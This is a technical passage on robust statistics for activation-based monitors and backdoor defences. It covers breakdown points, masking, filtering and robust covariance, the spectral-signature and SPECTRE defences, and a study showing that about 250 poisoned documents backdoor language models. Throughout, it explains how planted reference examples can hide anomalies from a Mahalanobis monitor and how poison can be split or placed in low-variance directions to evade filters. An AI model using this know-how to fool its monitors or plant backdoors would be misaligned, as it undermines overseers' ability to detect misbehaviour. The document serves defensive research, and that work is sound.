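Estimators that are not equivariant can have breakdown points of up to 100%, but this may mean very little. If an operator knows that the true centre lies between −10 and 10, clipping the mean to that range keeps it from going to infinity. Similarly, the activations in Mahalanobis++ have length 1, so their mean cannot leave the unit ball and never breaks down in the formal sense. Corrupting 10% of the examples could still move it by as much as 0.2, which may be much larger than the normal variation in many directions.

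### From an estimate to a detection rule

A breakdown point describes an estimate, while an operator wants to know when the alarm will fail. Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, connected the two by defining outliers according to their position relative to the distribution of good data, whatever process produced them. For a Gaussian in *p* dimensions with mean *μ* and covariance Σ, the α-outlier region is

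out(α, *μ*, Σ) = { *x* : (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) > *χ*²ₚ,₁₋α }

where *χ*²ₚ,₁₋α is the chi-squared cutoff that a good point exceeds with probability α. Since *μ* and Σ are unknown, a detection rule replaces them with estimates and uses a cutoff calibrated for those estimates.

The method adjusts α to the sample size, using αₙ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*n*), so that, with probability 1 − α, a clean sample has no points in the outlier region. With 1,000 points in 30 dimensions and α = 5%, the cutoff for squared distance rises from 47, the usual 97.5% value, to about 70. This greatly reduces false alarms, but an outlier must be further away to be flagged.

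Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, give definitions of two breakdown points for such rules, slightly adapted from the 1993 paper. Both start with *n* regular points and add *k* outliers:

- The **masking breakdown point** is *k*/(*n* + *k*) for the smallest *k* at which the rule can miss an outlier that is arbitrarily far away.
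- The **swamping breakdown point** is *k*/(*n* + *k*) for the smallest *k* at which the added outliers can make the rule classify a regular point as an arbitrarily extreme outlier.

These definitions measure contamination by added points, whereas the Donoho–Huber formula uses replaced points. With nine clean readings, the median breaks down once five are replaced (56% of the sample) or nine bad ones are added (50% of the enlarged sample). Serfling (2009) proves in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* that if the two versions approach limits as the sample grows, those limits are the same. The difference therefore rarely matters in practice.

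A rule based on the ordinary mean and covariance can break down with two added outliers, one at distance *t* and the other at *t*². As *t* grows, the second inflates the standard deviation so much that the first scores only about 1/√*N* in a sample of *N* points, even though it is moving farther from the good data. If a monitor scores new inputs, one planted reference example is enough to hide an anomaly, as when an example at 1,000 hid an anomaly at 10.

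In *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules* (1997; journal version 1999), Becker and Gather extended this approach to data with many dimensions. They found that estimators with high breakdown points protect the resulting outlier identification rule against breakdown by masking.

The left-hand inequality for the Mahalanobis distance shows why. If there are too few outliers to send the estimated centre *m* to infinity or make the covariance explode, ‖*m*‖ and *λ*₁ stay below fixed limits. For an outlier far enough away, ‖*x* − *m*‖²/*λ*₁ then exceeds any given finite cutoff, so the rule flags it. Masking breakdown therefore requires enough contamination to break the centre or explode the covariance.

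The right-hand inequality gives a matching result for swamping. If *m* stays bounded and *λ*ₚ stays above a positive constant, the distances of regular points also stay bounded. Those distances may still exceed the cutoff, so this rules out only the most extreme form of swamping.

Schultze and Pawlitschko prove specific breakdown points for exponentially distributed data, a common model for component lifetimes. Their rules test the largest observation, remove it if it counts as an outlier, and then test the next largest. When the rule estimates the scale of the data with a median, its masking breakdown point is 1/2. When it uses the mean and has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a clean sample, about 10% contamination can hide arbitrarily large outliers among 1,000 observations. The contamination needed falls towards zero as the sample grows, because the cutoff rises. The swamping breakdown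 point is at least 1/2 for both rules.

### The largest outlier that can pass

A high breakdown point guarantees that the estimate stays finite, but the estimate can still be badly wrong. Becker and Gather therefore also studied the "largest nonidentifiable outlier", the most distant outlier that a detection rule can miss when an adversary places a given number of outliers in the worst possible positions. This measure applies when there are too few outliers to cause masking breakdown.

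The table shows how this distance grows, using the nine normal readings from 1 to 9. In this example, the planted readings all lie above the normal ones, and the rule flags anything more than three scaled MADs from the median. The last column gives the distance from the mean of the nine normal readings, in units of their standard deviation.

| Planted readings | Share of data | Median | MAD | Highest reading that passes | Distance from normal mean |
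|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 2 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 18% | 6 | 3 | 19.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 31% | 7 | 4 | 24.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 8 | 6 | 34.7 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 47% | 9 | 8 | 44.6 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 50% | Unbounded | Unbounded | No limit | No limit |

The median-based rule caught planted readings at 40 and 42, but it would miss two at 18, which a fit to the clean data would have flagged. Two planted readings raised the cutoff from 13.9 to 19.3 without breaking the median or the MAD. With eight planted readings, contamination is still below the rule's breakdown point, but the rule would miss an anomaly more than 14 standard deviations away.

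For large exponential samples, Schultze and Pawlitschko show that the largest outlier that can pass is approximately the clean-data cutoff multiplied by *e*ᵇ, where *b* is the greatest possible bias in the logarithm of the estimated scale. With a median-based scale, this factor is about 1.6 at 25% contamination and 2.6 at 40%. The estimator's bias therefore determines how large an outlier an adversary can get past the detector, while the breakdown point shows only the contamination level at which that size becomes unlimited.

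Two rules can therefore have the same breakdown point but offer different protection. The 1993 paper found that robust estimators and outward testing, which starts from a central group of points and works outwards, both achieve the highest possible breakdown points, but that the robust estimators did better when the worst case was examined more closely. Becker and Gather (1998) showed that high-breakdown estimators do not guarantee that the maximum asymptotic bias of a multivariate detection rule stays bounded.

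*The largest nonidentifiable outlier* (Becker and Gather, 2000) used simulations to find how far away outliers had to be before rules based on different robust estimators detected them. Filzmoser reports that the MCD generally gave the worst results in a comparison Becker and Gather published the following year. He used it anyway because standard statistical software includes it.

Filzmoser's simulations show how the cutoff affects detection of moderate outliers. He compared a rule using the fixed 97.5% chi-squared cutoff with Becker and Gather's rule, which adjusts for sample size. Both used the MCD, and 10% of the data were outliers.

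| Good data | Rule | Outliers flagged | Good points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1,000 points in 30 dimensions | Fixed cutoff | 100% | 4% |
| Gaussian, 1,000 points in 30 dimensions | Adjusted cutoff | 84% | 0% |
| Heavy-tailed, 200 points in 5 dimensions | Fixed cutoff | 100% | 20% |
| Heavy-tailed, 200 points in 5 dimensions | Adjusted cutoff | 57% | 5% |

In the Gaussian test, the outlier group was centred about 8 standard deviations from the centre of the good data. Filzmoser expected all the methods to give essentially the same good results for outliers more than six times as far away. Extreme outliers are the easiest case for a robust detector, so an adversary who knows the rule would choose moderate ones.

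The MCD's response to outliers favours the same strategy. On Gaussian data, a few very distant outliers do not affect its estimate of the centre, because they never enter the chosen subset. Planted examples closer to the good data can enter the subset, or pass the reweighting cutoff and enter the final fit, where they pull the estimates towards themselves.

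## Do these guarantees hold in thousands of dimensions?

The 50% ceiling on breakdown points is within reach only when examples far outnumber dimensions. For *n* examples in *p* dimensions, the highest breakdown point that an affine equivariant covariance estimator can have is

⌊(*n* − *p* + 1)/2⌋ / *n*

Laurie Davies proved this bound in 1987. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Rousseeuw (2005) calls it sharp, meaning that some estimators reach it. The MCD reaches it if the operator chooses the best *h*.

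The bound follows from Davies and Gather's limit of (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the share of the data on one hyperplane. Any *p* points share a hyperplane, so Δ is at least *p*/*n* even in clean data with no special structure. An adversary can leave those *p* points where they are and stretch half of the others away from the hyperplane. The estimator then cannot identify the genuine half.

For activations with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3-8B, the bound gives these limits:

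| Reference examples | Highest possible breakdown point |
|---|---|
| 4,096 or fewer | No guarantee |
| 4,097 | 0.02% (one example) |
| 5,000 | 9% |
| 8,192 | 25% |
| 20,480 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 48% |

With 4,096 examples or fewer, the clean examples all lie on one hyperplane, so their covariance has an eigenvalue of zero even without an adversary. Rousseeuw proves that the same limit applies to affine equivariant estimates of the centre, provided the estimate stays away from the edge of the data cloud. According to *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020), nobody had yet found an affine equivariant estimator that reaches this limit and is efficient to compute.

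The limit is much lower when corruption affects single entries instead of whole examples. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) shows that affine equivariant covariance estimators then tolerate only a fraction of about 1/*p* bad values in *p* dimensions, or 0.024% in 4,096 dimensions. If each entry is wrong in a different 0.024% of the examples, no example is entirely clean. This lower limit probably matters more for numerical faults than for planted prompts, which can change the whole activation.

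Even a breakdown point near 50% may offer little protection in high dimensions. Rocke (1996), in *Robustness properties of S-estimators of multivariate location and shape in high dimension*, found that some estimators with high breakdown points fail to reject points far from the rest. S-estimators smoothly reduce an example's weight as its distance grows. With Tukey's biweight, a common weighting function, and a 50% breakdown point, an example in 4,096 dimensions keeps some weight until its Mahalanobis distance reaches about 141, while normal examples lie at about 64. An outlier 50 standard deviations away in one direction would still get about 70% of a normal example's weight, even if the estimator started from the correct mean and covariance.

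### How filtering protects the mean

A newer approach is less general because it assumes that the clean data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. It uses that assumption to find the outliers that distort the estimate. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced the main algorithm, called filtering.

Harmful outliers can look ordinary when checked one at a time. Suppose clean activations have variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, so they typically lie about 64 from the mean. An adversary can place planted examples exactly 64 from the mean, all in the same direction. If these make up 1% of the reference set, they move the mean by 0.64, but checking each example's distance from the mean won't reveal them.

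Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why such a group can still be found. If a fraction ε of the examples moves the mean by *δ* in some direction, those examples must lie at least *δ*/ε from the true mean in that direction, on average. They therefore add at least

ε(*δ*/ε)² = *δ*²/ε

to the variance. In this example, that is 0.64²/0.01, or about 41, in a direction where clean data have a variance of 1. Filtering looks for this excess:

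1. Compute the mean and covariance, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to what clean data would produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the median along that direction.
4. Find a distance beyond which there are many more examples than clean data would have, remove them, and return to step 1.

Each pass may remove some clean examples, but for Gaussian data, at least two thirds of the examples it removes are outliers. Filtering can also leave outliers in. If these point in random directions, their effects on the mean largely cancel out. But a nearest-neighbour detector that stores the remaining examples could still miss a future anomaly if any planted examples close to it are among them.

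Simpler methods that treat each entry separately can do much worse. Suppose 1% of the reference examples exceed the clean mean by exactly 1 in every entry. Their distance from the mean is 64, which is ordinary for a clean example. Each entry's median shifts by only about 0.013, but over 4,096 entries these shifts combine into a distance of 0.81. The error of the coordinatewise median can grow as ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the examples, can have an error of the same order.

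For Gaussian data, filtering has an error of at most order ε√log(1/ε). At 1% contamination, this is about 0.02 in any number of dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. More data can't reduce the error to zero, because an adversary can make two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε produce the same contaminated distribution.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) tested the filter with 10% contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions. Its error was almost identical to that of the clean examples' mean, while the errors of the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the dimension. The researchers had to tune the removal threshold to get this performance. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

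A more accurate mean does little by itself to improve a Mahalanobis detector. An error of 0.81 in the mean raises a normal input's squared distance by only about 0.7 on average, and that distance has a standard deviation of about 90. Planted examples hide anomalies mainly by inflating the variance, so the operator also needs a robust covariance estimate. The filter for the mean can't supply one, because step 2 requires the operator to already know the clean variance.

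### The price of a robust covariance

Contamination can hide a direction of low clean variance from the overall covariance. Suppose clean activations have variance 0.5 in one direction and 1 in all the others. An adversary plants 1% of the examples, half of them at +7.1 and half at −7.1 in that direction. The mean stays at zero and the variance rises to about 1, matching the other directions. An anomaly in that direction then gets only about half the squared distance it would get under the clean variance.

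The planted examples do show up in the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the values), which is about 26 in this direction, compared with 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1. The filter for covariance therefore follows the same steps as the filter for the mean but looks for excess fourth moments. In effect, it searches over all combinations of products of two entries. There are about 8.4 million such products in 4,096 dimensions, and a table comparing every pair of them would have about 70 trillion cells.

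The number of examples required also rises sharply:

| Task | Examples needed, without constants or logarithms | With *d* = 4,096 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, when the covariance is known | *d*/ε² | 41 million |
| Covariance to within a constant factor, with unlimited computing time | *d* | 4,096 |
| The same, with known efficient algorithms | *d*² | 17 million |
| Covariance to high accuracy over all directions together | *d*²/ε² | 168 billion |

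Storing 168 billion activations at two bytes per entry would take about 1.4 petabytes. The missing constants could make the real requirement much larger or smaller, so the table mainly shows how the requirement grows with dimension.

The last row uses a strict error measure, which sums the squared relative errors over all directions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, point out that this measure requires on the order of *d*² examples even without contamination. It still matters for a detector that sums thousands of terms. If the variances were all 4.6% too high or all 4.6% too low, the average squared distance would move by about 188, or two standard deviations. If 4.6% were instead the limit on the strict measure, the average could move by only about 3.

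The gap between the second and third rows may be unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart studied statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of chosen functions and include a wide range of known methods. They proved that any such algorithm that estimates the covariance to within a factor of two in every direction needs either nearly *d*² examples or a running time exponential in a power of *d*. In their proof, the informative part of the data lies in one unknown direction, where the first few moments match those of a Gaussian, much as in the ±7.1 example.

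*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) extended this evidence to sum-of-squares algorithms, a broad family that uses convex optimisation. Neither result rules out every efficient algorithm. For some related problems, a method called lattice reduction finds the hidden direction with far fewer examples, but it fails if the data contain a small amount of noise.

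Filtering can also need fewer examples in practice than the formula suggests. The 2017 covariance tests, with 5% contamination in 100 dimensions, used 20,000 examples, while *d*²/ε² would be 4 million, and the excess error was only about 0.0001. However, the researchers chose a few fixed patterns of contamination, such as placing every planted example at zero, and an adversary who knew the algorithm might have done more damage. They stopped at 100 dimensions because their computer ran out of memory.

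### What the cheaper methods give up

An operator can reduce the number of dimensions before estimating anything. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096-dimensional activations from an image classifier and only 5,000 clean examples per class, so they projected the activations onto the *k* directions of greatest variance. With *k* = 60, the breakdown limit rises from 9% to 49%. The number of examples is still far below *d*²/ε², which is 1.4 million for 60 dimensions and 5% contamination.

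The projection can also remove the anomaly. Hayase and colleagues found that the direction separating poisoned images from clean ones often had low variance, so a small *k* may leave it out. A large *k* can include directions where clean data have heavy tails, which distort the robust covariance estimate when there are few examples. In one of their tests, *k* = 60 failed completely. Their defence, SPECTRE, chooses *k* from the data.

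Some guarantees depend on the effective rank instead of the number of dimensions. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, so it is small when a few directions dominate. *Covariance Estimation* (2022) proves such bounds for contaminated and heavy-tailed data, and *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2022) gives an estimator that standard numerical methods can compute. But these bounds limit the error relative to the largest variance, while the Mahalanobis distance divides by every variance, including the smallest. If the largest variance is 1,000, a 1% error is 10, which could completely obscure a direction with variance 0.1.

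Knowing the structure of the covariance in advance can help too. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) derives nearly optimal error rates when the true covariance matrix belongs to a known set, such as matrices with most correlations close to zero. The result requires Gaussian data and contamination below 1/32 (about 3%). It helps a detector only if the operator has good reason to believe that clean activations have the assumed structure.

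The regularised MCD works even with fewer examples than dimensions. Hubert and colleagues describe it as an extension that prevents the covariance from becoming singular. Like shrinkage, it blends the covariance of the chosen subset with a simpler target matrix, which is the operator's prior guess at the covariance. The estimate can't implode, but in directions where the subset doesn't vary, it depends entirely on that guess.

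A diagonal covariance needs the fewest examples but ignores correlations. Small biases can also add up across entries, even if the operator estimates each entry's spread with the MAD. The planted examples that exceed the mean by 1 in every entry all have ordinary lengths, but at 1% contamination they raise each MAD-based variance by about 2.4%. This lowers the average squared distance of normal inputs by about 95, or roughly one standard deviation.

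### How well does a Gaussian describe activations?

Most of the guarantees for filtering assume that clean data form a single cloud with thin tails. Sun and colleagues found, using normality tests, that this assumption can fail for image classifiers. Language model activations are likely to depart from a Gaussian in other ways too. They differ by task and language, as the false alarms on Swahili conversations suggest. In many models, a few activation entries are also far larger than the rest, especially at the first token.

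Heavy tails weaken the guarantee for the mean. If the operator knows only that the variance in every direction is at most 1, the best possible error is on the order of √ε instead of roughly ε. At 1% contamination, that is 0.1 instead of about 0.02, again ignoring constants. The effect on covariance filtering may be worse, because heavy-tailed data have large fourth moments even without contamination. Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, has a fourth moment of 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so a filter calibrated for Gaussian data would start removing clean examples.

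Some newer methods allow heavy tails. Ozminkowski and colleagues cite a method by Novikov for elliptical distributions, whose contours have the same shape as a Gaussian's but whose tails can be much heavier. The method still needs about *d*²/ε² examples, times logarithmic factors. Its error bound requires ε to exceed a constant times log(*d*)/√*d*, which is 13% for 4,096 dimensions if the constant is 1. An operator with 1% contamination would then get only the accuracy guaranteed for 13%. Elliptical distributions also can't represent separate clusters for code, email and different languages.

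Very large entries cause a different problem. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other 4,095 each have a standard deviation of 1. The large entry accounts for 99.6% of the total variance, so the effective rank is about 1.004. A bound based on effective rank would look excellent but give almost no information about the other entries. Projecting onto the directions of greatest variance would favour the same entry. An affine equivariant estimator avoids this by ignoring scale, but it needs enough examples to estimate all 4,096 dimensions.

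### When legitimate inputs look like contamination

Small clusters matter most. A filter detects any group that adds variance in one direction, whether an adversary planted it or a few users write in an uncommon language. Suppose 2% of the reference examples form a legitimate cluster 20 standard deviations from the rest. The cluster raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 8.8, so a filter set for a variance of 1 will probably remove it.

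With the usual 2.5% cutoff in 4,096 dimensions, a robust detector that had removed the cluster would flag about 99% of new inputs from it, compared with about 7% for a detector that uses the ordinary mean and covariance. If the cluster makes up 2% of normal traffic, the overall false positive rate rises to only 4.4%, so an operator who monitors just that rate may not notice that the detector has blocked nearly everyone in one group.

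Diakonikolas and colleagues applied their filter to the genetic data of 1,387 Europeans. In an earlier study, plotting the two main directions of variation had produced a rough map of Europe. The researchers added artificial noise, which ruined the map, and their filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and the researchers thought any robust algorithm could reasonably treat them as outliers.

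That may be acceptable for drawing a map, but a monitor also has to work for rare users. An operator can't tell from the activations alone whether a small group is legitimate, as with Christiano's rare but innocent reasons. They need other evidence, such as who submitted the examples or what the examples contain. Reading everything the filter removes is feasible for moderately sized reference sets. If the filter removes 1% of 100,000 examples, that means reading 1,000 prompts.

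An operator could instead fit a separate mean and covariance to each kind of input, which keeps known minorities from looking like outliers. But this divides the reference set. If 100,000 examples are split into ten equal groups, each group has 10,000, and the highest possible breakdown point drops from 48% to 29.5%. An adversary who controls 1% of all the examples could also concentrate them in one group, where they would make up 10%. With 100 groups of 1,000, each group has fewer examples than dimensions, and the breakdown guarantee for a full covariance no longer holds.

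## Can robust statistics find poisoned examples in real networks?

Researchers have tested robust statistics on neural networks mainly by trying to clean poisoned training sets. An adversary plants a backdoor by adding examples that contain a trigger to the training data. The defender has no clean data for comparison and searches the activations for the planted examples. An operator with a contaminated reference set faces much the same problem, so a filter that finds poisoned training examples might also help clean the reference set.

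In a typical image experiment, the attacker takes photographs of trucks, changes one pixel in each, and labels them "deer". A network trained on this data still recognises ordinary trucks and deer, but classifies a truck with the altered pixel as a deer. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can see the training data and knows the network's design, and that the defender trains it.

### Spectral signatures

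Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, started this line of work. They used the idea behind filtering, that a group of outliers that shifts the mean must also add variance in the direction of the shift. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including the poison.
2. For each class, record every example's activation at a late layer and subtract the class average.
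3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared displacement along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest amount of poison expected, and train a new network on the rest.

Training on the poison first makes it easier to find, because the trigger reliably predicts the label and training tends to amplify it. The method failed when the researchers applied it to the images themselves, where a one-pixel trigger is tiny compared with the natural differences between photographs.

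Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Suppose a fraction ε of a class is poison, and neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have variance above *σ*² in any direction. If the two groups' means are at least *σ*√(6/ε) apart, there is a threshold along the top direction with fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples short of it. The guarantee requires the means to be 11*σ* apart at 5% poison and 24*σ* apart at 1%.

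They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In most tests, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst of the main tests, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified 2% of triggered images, down from 74%.

### Why the top direction can miss the poison

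Hayase and colleagues found that, with a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack worked and this defence failed when there were between roughly 64 and 256 poisoned images. With 125, the defence raised the attack's success rate from 63% to 83% because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. Tran and colleagues had usually defended successfully against 250 poisoned images, so whether the defence fails also depends on the trigger and the classes.

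The method fails when clean activations vary much more in some directions than in the one that separates the poison. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in their most variable direction and 0.5 in the separating direction. An attacker adds 125 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones, with activations 5 units (ten standard deviations) from the clean mean in the separating direction. This raises the variance in that direction from 0.25 to about 0.85. The most variable direction still has a variance of 100, and the poisoned images look ordinary along it.

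Hayase and colleagues found that poison is often hidden in low-variance directions like this one. A likely reason is that a small, consistent shift is enough to change the network's answer, while photographs of deer vary in many larger ways that don't affect it.

Dividing each direction's variance by its clean variance makes the separating direction the most variable one. In the example, the variance in the top direction falls from 100 to about 1, while the variance in the separating direction rises from 0.85 to 0.85/0.25, or about 3.4. But the defender doesn't know the clean variances and has to estimate them from poisoned data.

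SPECTRE, the defence that Hayase and colleagues built, does this with a robust estimator:

1. Project the 4,096-dimensional activations onto the *k* directions of greatest variance.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with the filter that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested in 2017.
3. Whiten all the activations using these estimates.
4. Compute each example's quantum entropy (QUE) score, which gives the most weight to directions with excess variance.
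5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, again 1.5 times the expected amount of poison, and retrain.

The defender also has to choose *k* without knowing which examples are poisoned. SPECTRE tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspects, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the remaining examples, and computes the average QUE score. A high average suggests that it removed the right examples, because poisoned examples score higher when the covariance is estimated from clean data. Comparing this average across classes also identified the attacker's target class in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

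An attacker can make detection harder by splitting the poison into groups, each with a different pixel, and then using all the pixels together in the attack. This spreads the extra variance over several directions. The table shows the attack's success rate after each defence.

| Pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
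| 1 | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| 2 | 500 | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| 3 | 250 | 91% | 37% | 0% |

SPECTRE did equally well against triggers made of faint stripes, and against poisoned images whose labels look correct to a person. The retrained networks kept their accuracy on clean images.

Hayase and colleagues also tested how much of this success came from the robust covariance. They ran SPECTRE without whitening, then with whitening based on the ordinary covariance. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

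| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One stripe pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two stripe patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Correct-looking labels | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

This is strong evidence that robust estimation can help in a real network, even with far fewer examples than the theory requires. It isn't always necessary, since the ordinary covariance was enough in the last row. The tests favoured the defender by giving SPECTRE the true amount of poison as an input, though Hayase and colleagues report that the results were not sensitive to the exact number of examples removed.

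### What would guarantee that filtering works?

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence. They study federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without sending their raw data to the central server, but the theorem also covers ordinary training. It uses these quantities:

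- *α* is the poisoned fraction, which other papers call ε.
- *n* is the number of examples (or clients), and *d* is the number of dimensions.
- *μ*_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the clean activations, and *μ*_p and Σ_p are those of the poisoned ones. Both groups follow Gaussian distributions.
- *ρ* = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(*μ*_p − *μ*_c)‖ is the distance between the two means after whitening with the clean covariance.
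- *ξ* is an upper limit on the poison's variance in any direction after the same whitening, and must be below 1.
- *m* is any positive whole number, and *c*ₘ and *c*′ₘ are constants that depend only on *m*.

Suppose *α* is small enough, *n* is at least of order *d*²/*α*³ (times logarithmic factors), and

*ρ* ≥ *c*ₘ √(log(1/*α*) + *ξ*)

Then, with probability at least 9/10, at most a fraction *c*′ₘ*α*ᵐ of the data left after filtering is poisoned. With *m* = 2, for example, filtering would reduce the poisoned fraction from 1% to something on the order of 0.01%.

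The proof first shows that the robust covariance is accurate enough that, after whitening, the top direction points towards the poison. The filter then removes the examples furthest out along that direction. The logarithm appears because some clean examples also lie far out. In Gaussian data, the most extreme fraction *α* begins roughly √(2 log(1/*α*)) standard deviations from the mean, so the poison has to lie further out than that. The *ξ* term allows for the poison's spread.

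These conditions are demanding. The poison must form one cluster that is tighter than the clean data in every direction, which excludes an attacker who splits it into groups. The required sample size is also far larger than the one the researchers used. They applied SPECTRE to 50 clients at a time in 32 dimensions, where *d*²/*α*³ is about 300,000 even at 15% poison. Some poison got past the filter in these experiments, and its effect built up over repeated training.

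Wang and colleagues also explain why the covariance has to be robust. In their counterexample, clean activations have a large variance in every direction except one, *u*, and all the poison sits at a single point along *u*. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost perpendicular to *u*. The poison lies near the centre of the clean data along that direction, so the filter removes clean examples and the poisoned share rises. Something similar probably happened to spectral signatures with 125 one-pixel images.

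Whitening with the ordinary covariance doesn't solve this, because that covariance includes the poison's contribution. Whitening with it gives the combined data a variance of 1 in every direction, including *u*. The search for the direction of highest variance then returns an arbitrary one, which is likely to be nearly perpendicular to *u* when there are many dimensions.

For instance, with 60 dimensions and 1% poison, masking keeps the poison within about 9.9 of the mean after ordinary whitening. Along a random direction, the poison would typically appear only about 1.3 from the mean, which is unremarkable. This counterexample applies to filters that examine only the top direction. A filter that used total squared length might still catch the poison, which could score up to 99, compared with about 60 for a typical clean example. At 5% poison, that filter would fail too, because masking limits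 the poison's score to 19.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The image experiments used small networks, and the poison made up between 1% and 10% of one class. Language models train on far more data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, not a fixed percentage of the data. Detection would be easier if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

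They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew in proportion to model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The goal was a model that produces gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack.

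Anthropic says the finding applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. More complex behaviour may also require more poisoned examples. But if the number an attacker needs stays roughly constant, the poisoned fraction shrinks as datasets grow.

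The table shows how this affects the conditions in the two theorems. The last two columns omit constants, and the last also omits logarithmic factors.

| Poisoned fraction | Separation in Tran and colleagues' theorem | Separation in Wang and colleagues' theorem | Examples in Wang and colleagues' theorem, with *d* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 250 images in a CIFAR-10 class) | 11 | 1.7 | 29 million |
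| 1% | 24 | 2.1 | 3.6 billion |
| 0.1% | 77 | 2.6 | 3.6 trillion |
| 0.00016% (250 documents for the largest model) | 1,900 | 3.7 | About 10²¹ |

The units of separation differ. Tran and colleagues measure it against the largest standard deviation in any direction, while Wang and colleagues measure it after whitening. With robust whitening, the required separation hardly increases as the poison becomes rarer, but the required number of examples soon becomes impossible. If *P* is the number of poisoned examples, then *α* = *P*/*n*, and the condition *n* ≥ *d*²/*α*³ becomes

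*P* ≥ (*dn*)^(2/3)

The theorem therefore needs more poison in a larger dataset, while the attacker does not.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and SPECTRE worked on images without meeting it. A more generous calculation assumes that the defender somehow knows the clean covariance exactly. If *P* poisoned examples lie *t* standard deviations out in the same direction, they add about *Pt*²/*n* to the variance there. Even clean Gaussian data vary by chance from one direction to another, which hides any excess smaller than about √(*d*/*n*). The top direction therefore starts to point towards the poison only when

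*t*² > √(*dn*) / *P*

With 250 poisoned examples in 4,096 dimensions, *t* must exceed about 4 in a dataset of 5,000 examples, 9 in one of 100,000, and 28 in one of 10 million. The required *t* grows only with the fourth root of *n*. A backdoor that strongly affects the activations might still be detectable in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples.

Discarding clean training data does much less harm than blocking a legitimate user, so a defender can use a filter that removes many clean documents for each poisoned one. The filter also doesn't have to find all the poison. In these experiments, removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But an attacker can compensate by planting more. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one common pretraining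 dataset.

Language models add two practical problems. Pretraining text has no class labels, so the defender can't search one small class at a time, where poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data. In CIFAR-10, for example, 250 poisoned images are about 5% of their class but only 0.5% of the whole training set. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also require training the model twice, once to reveal the poison and again without it, which would be very expensive for a large model.

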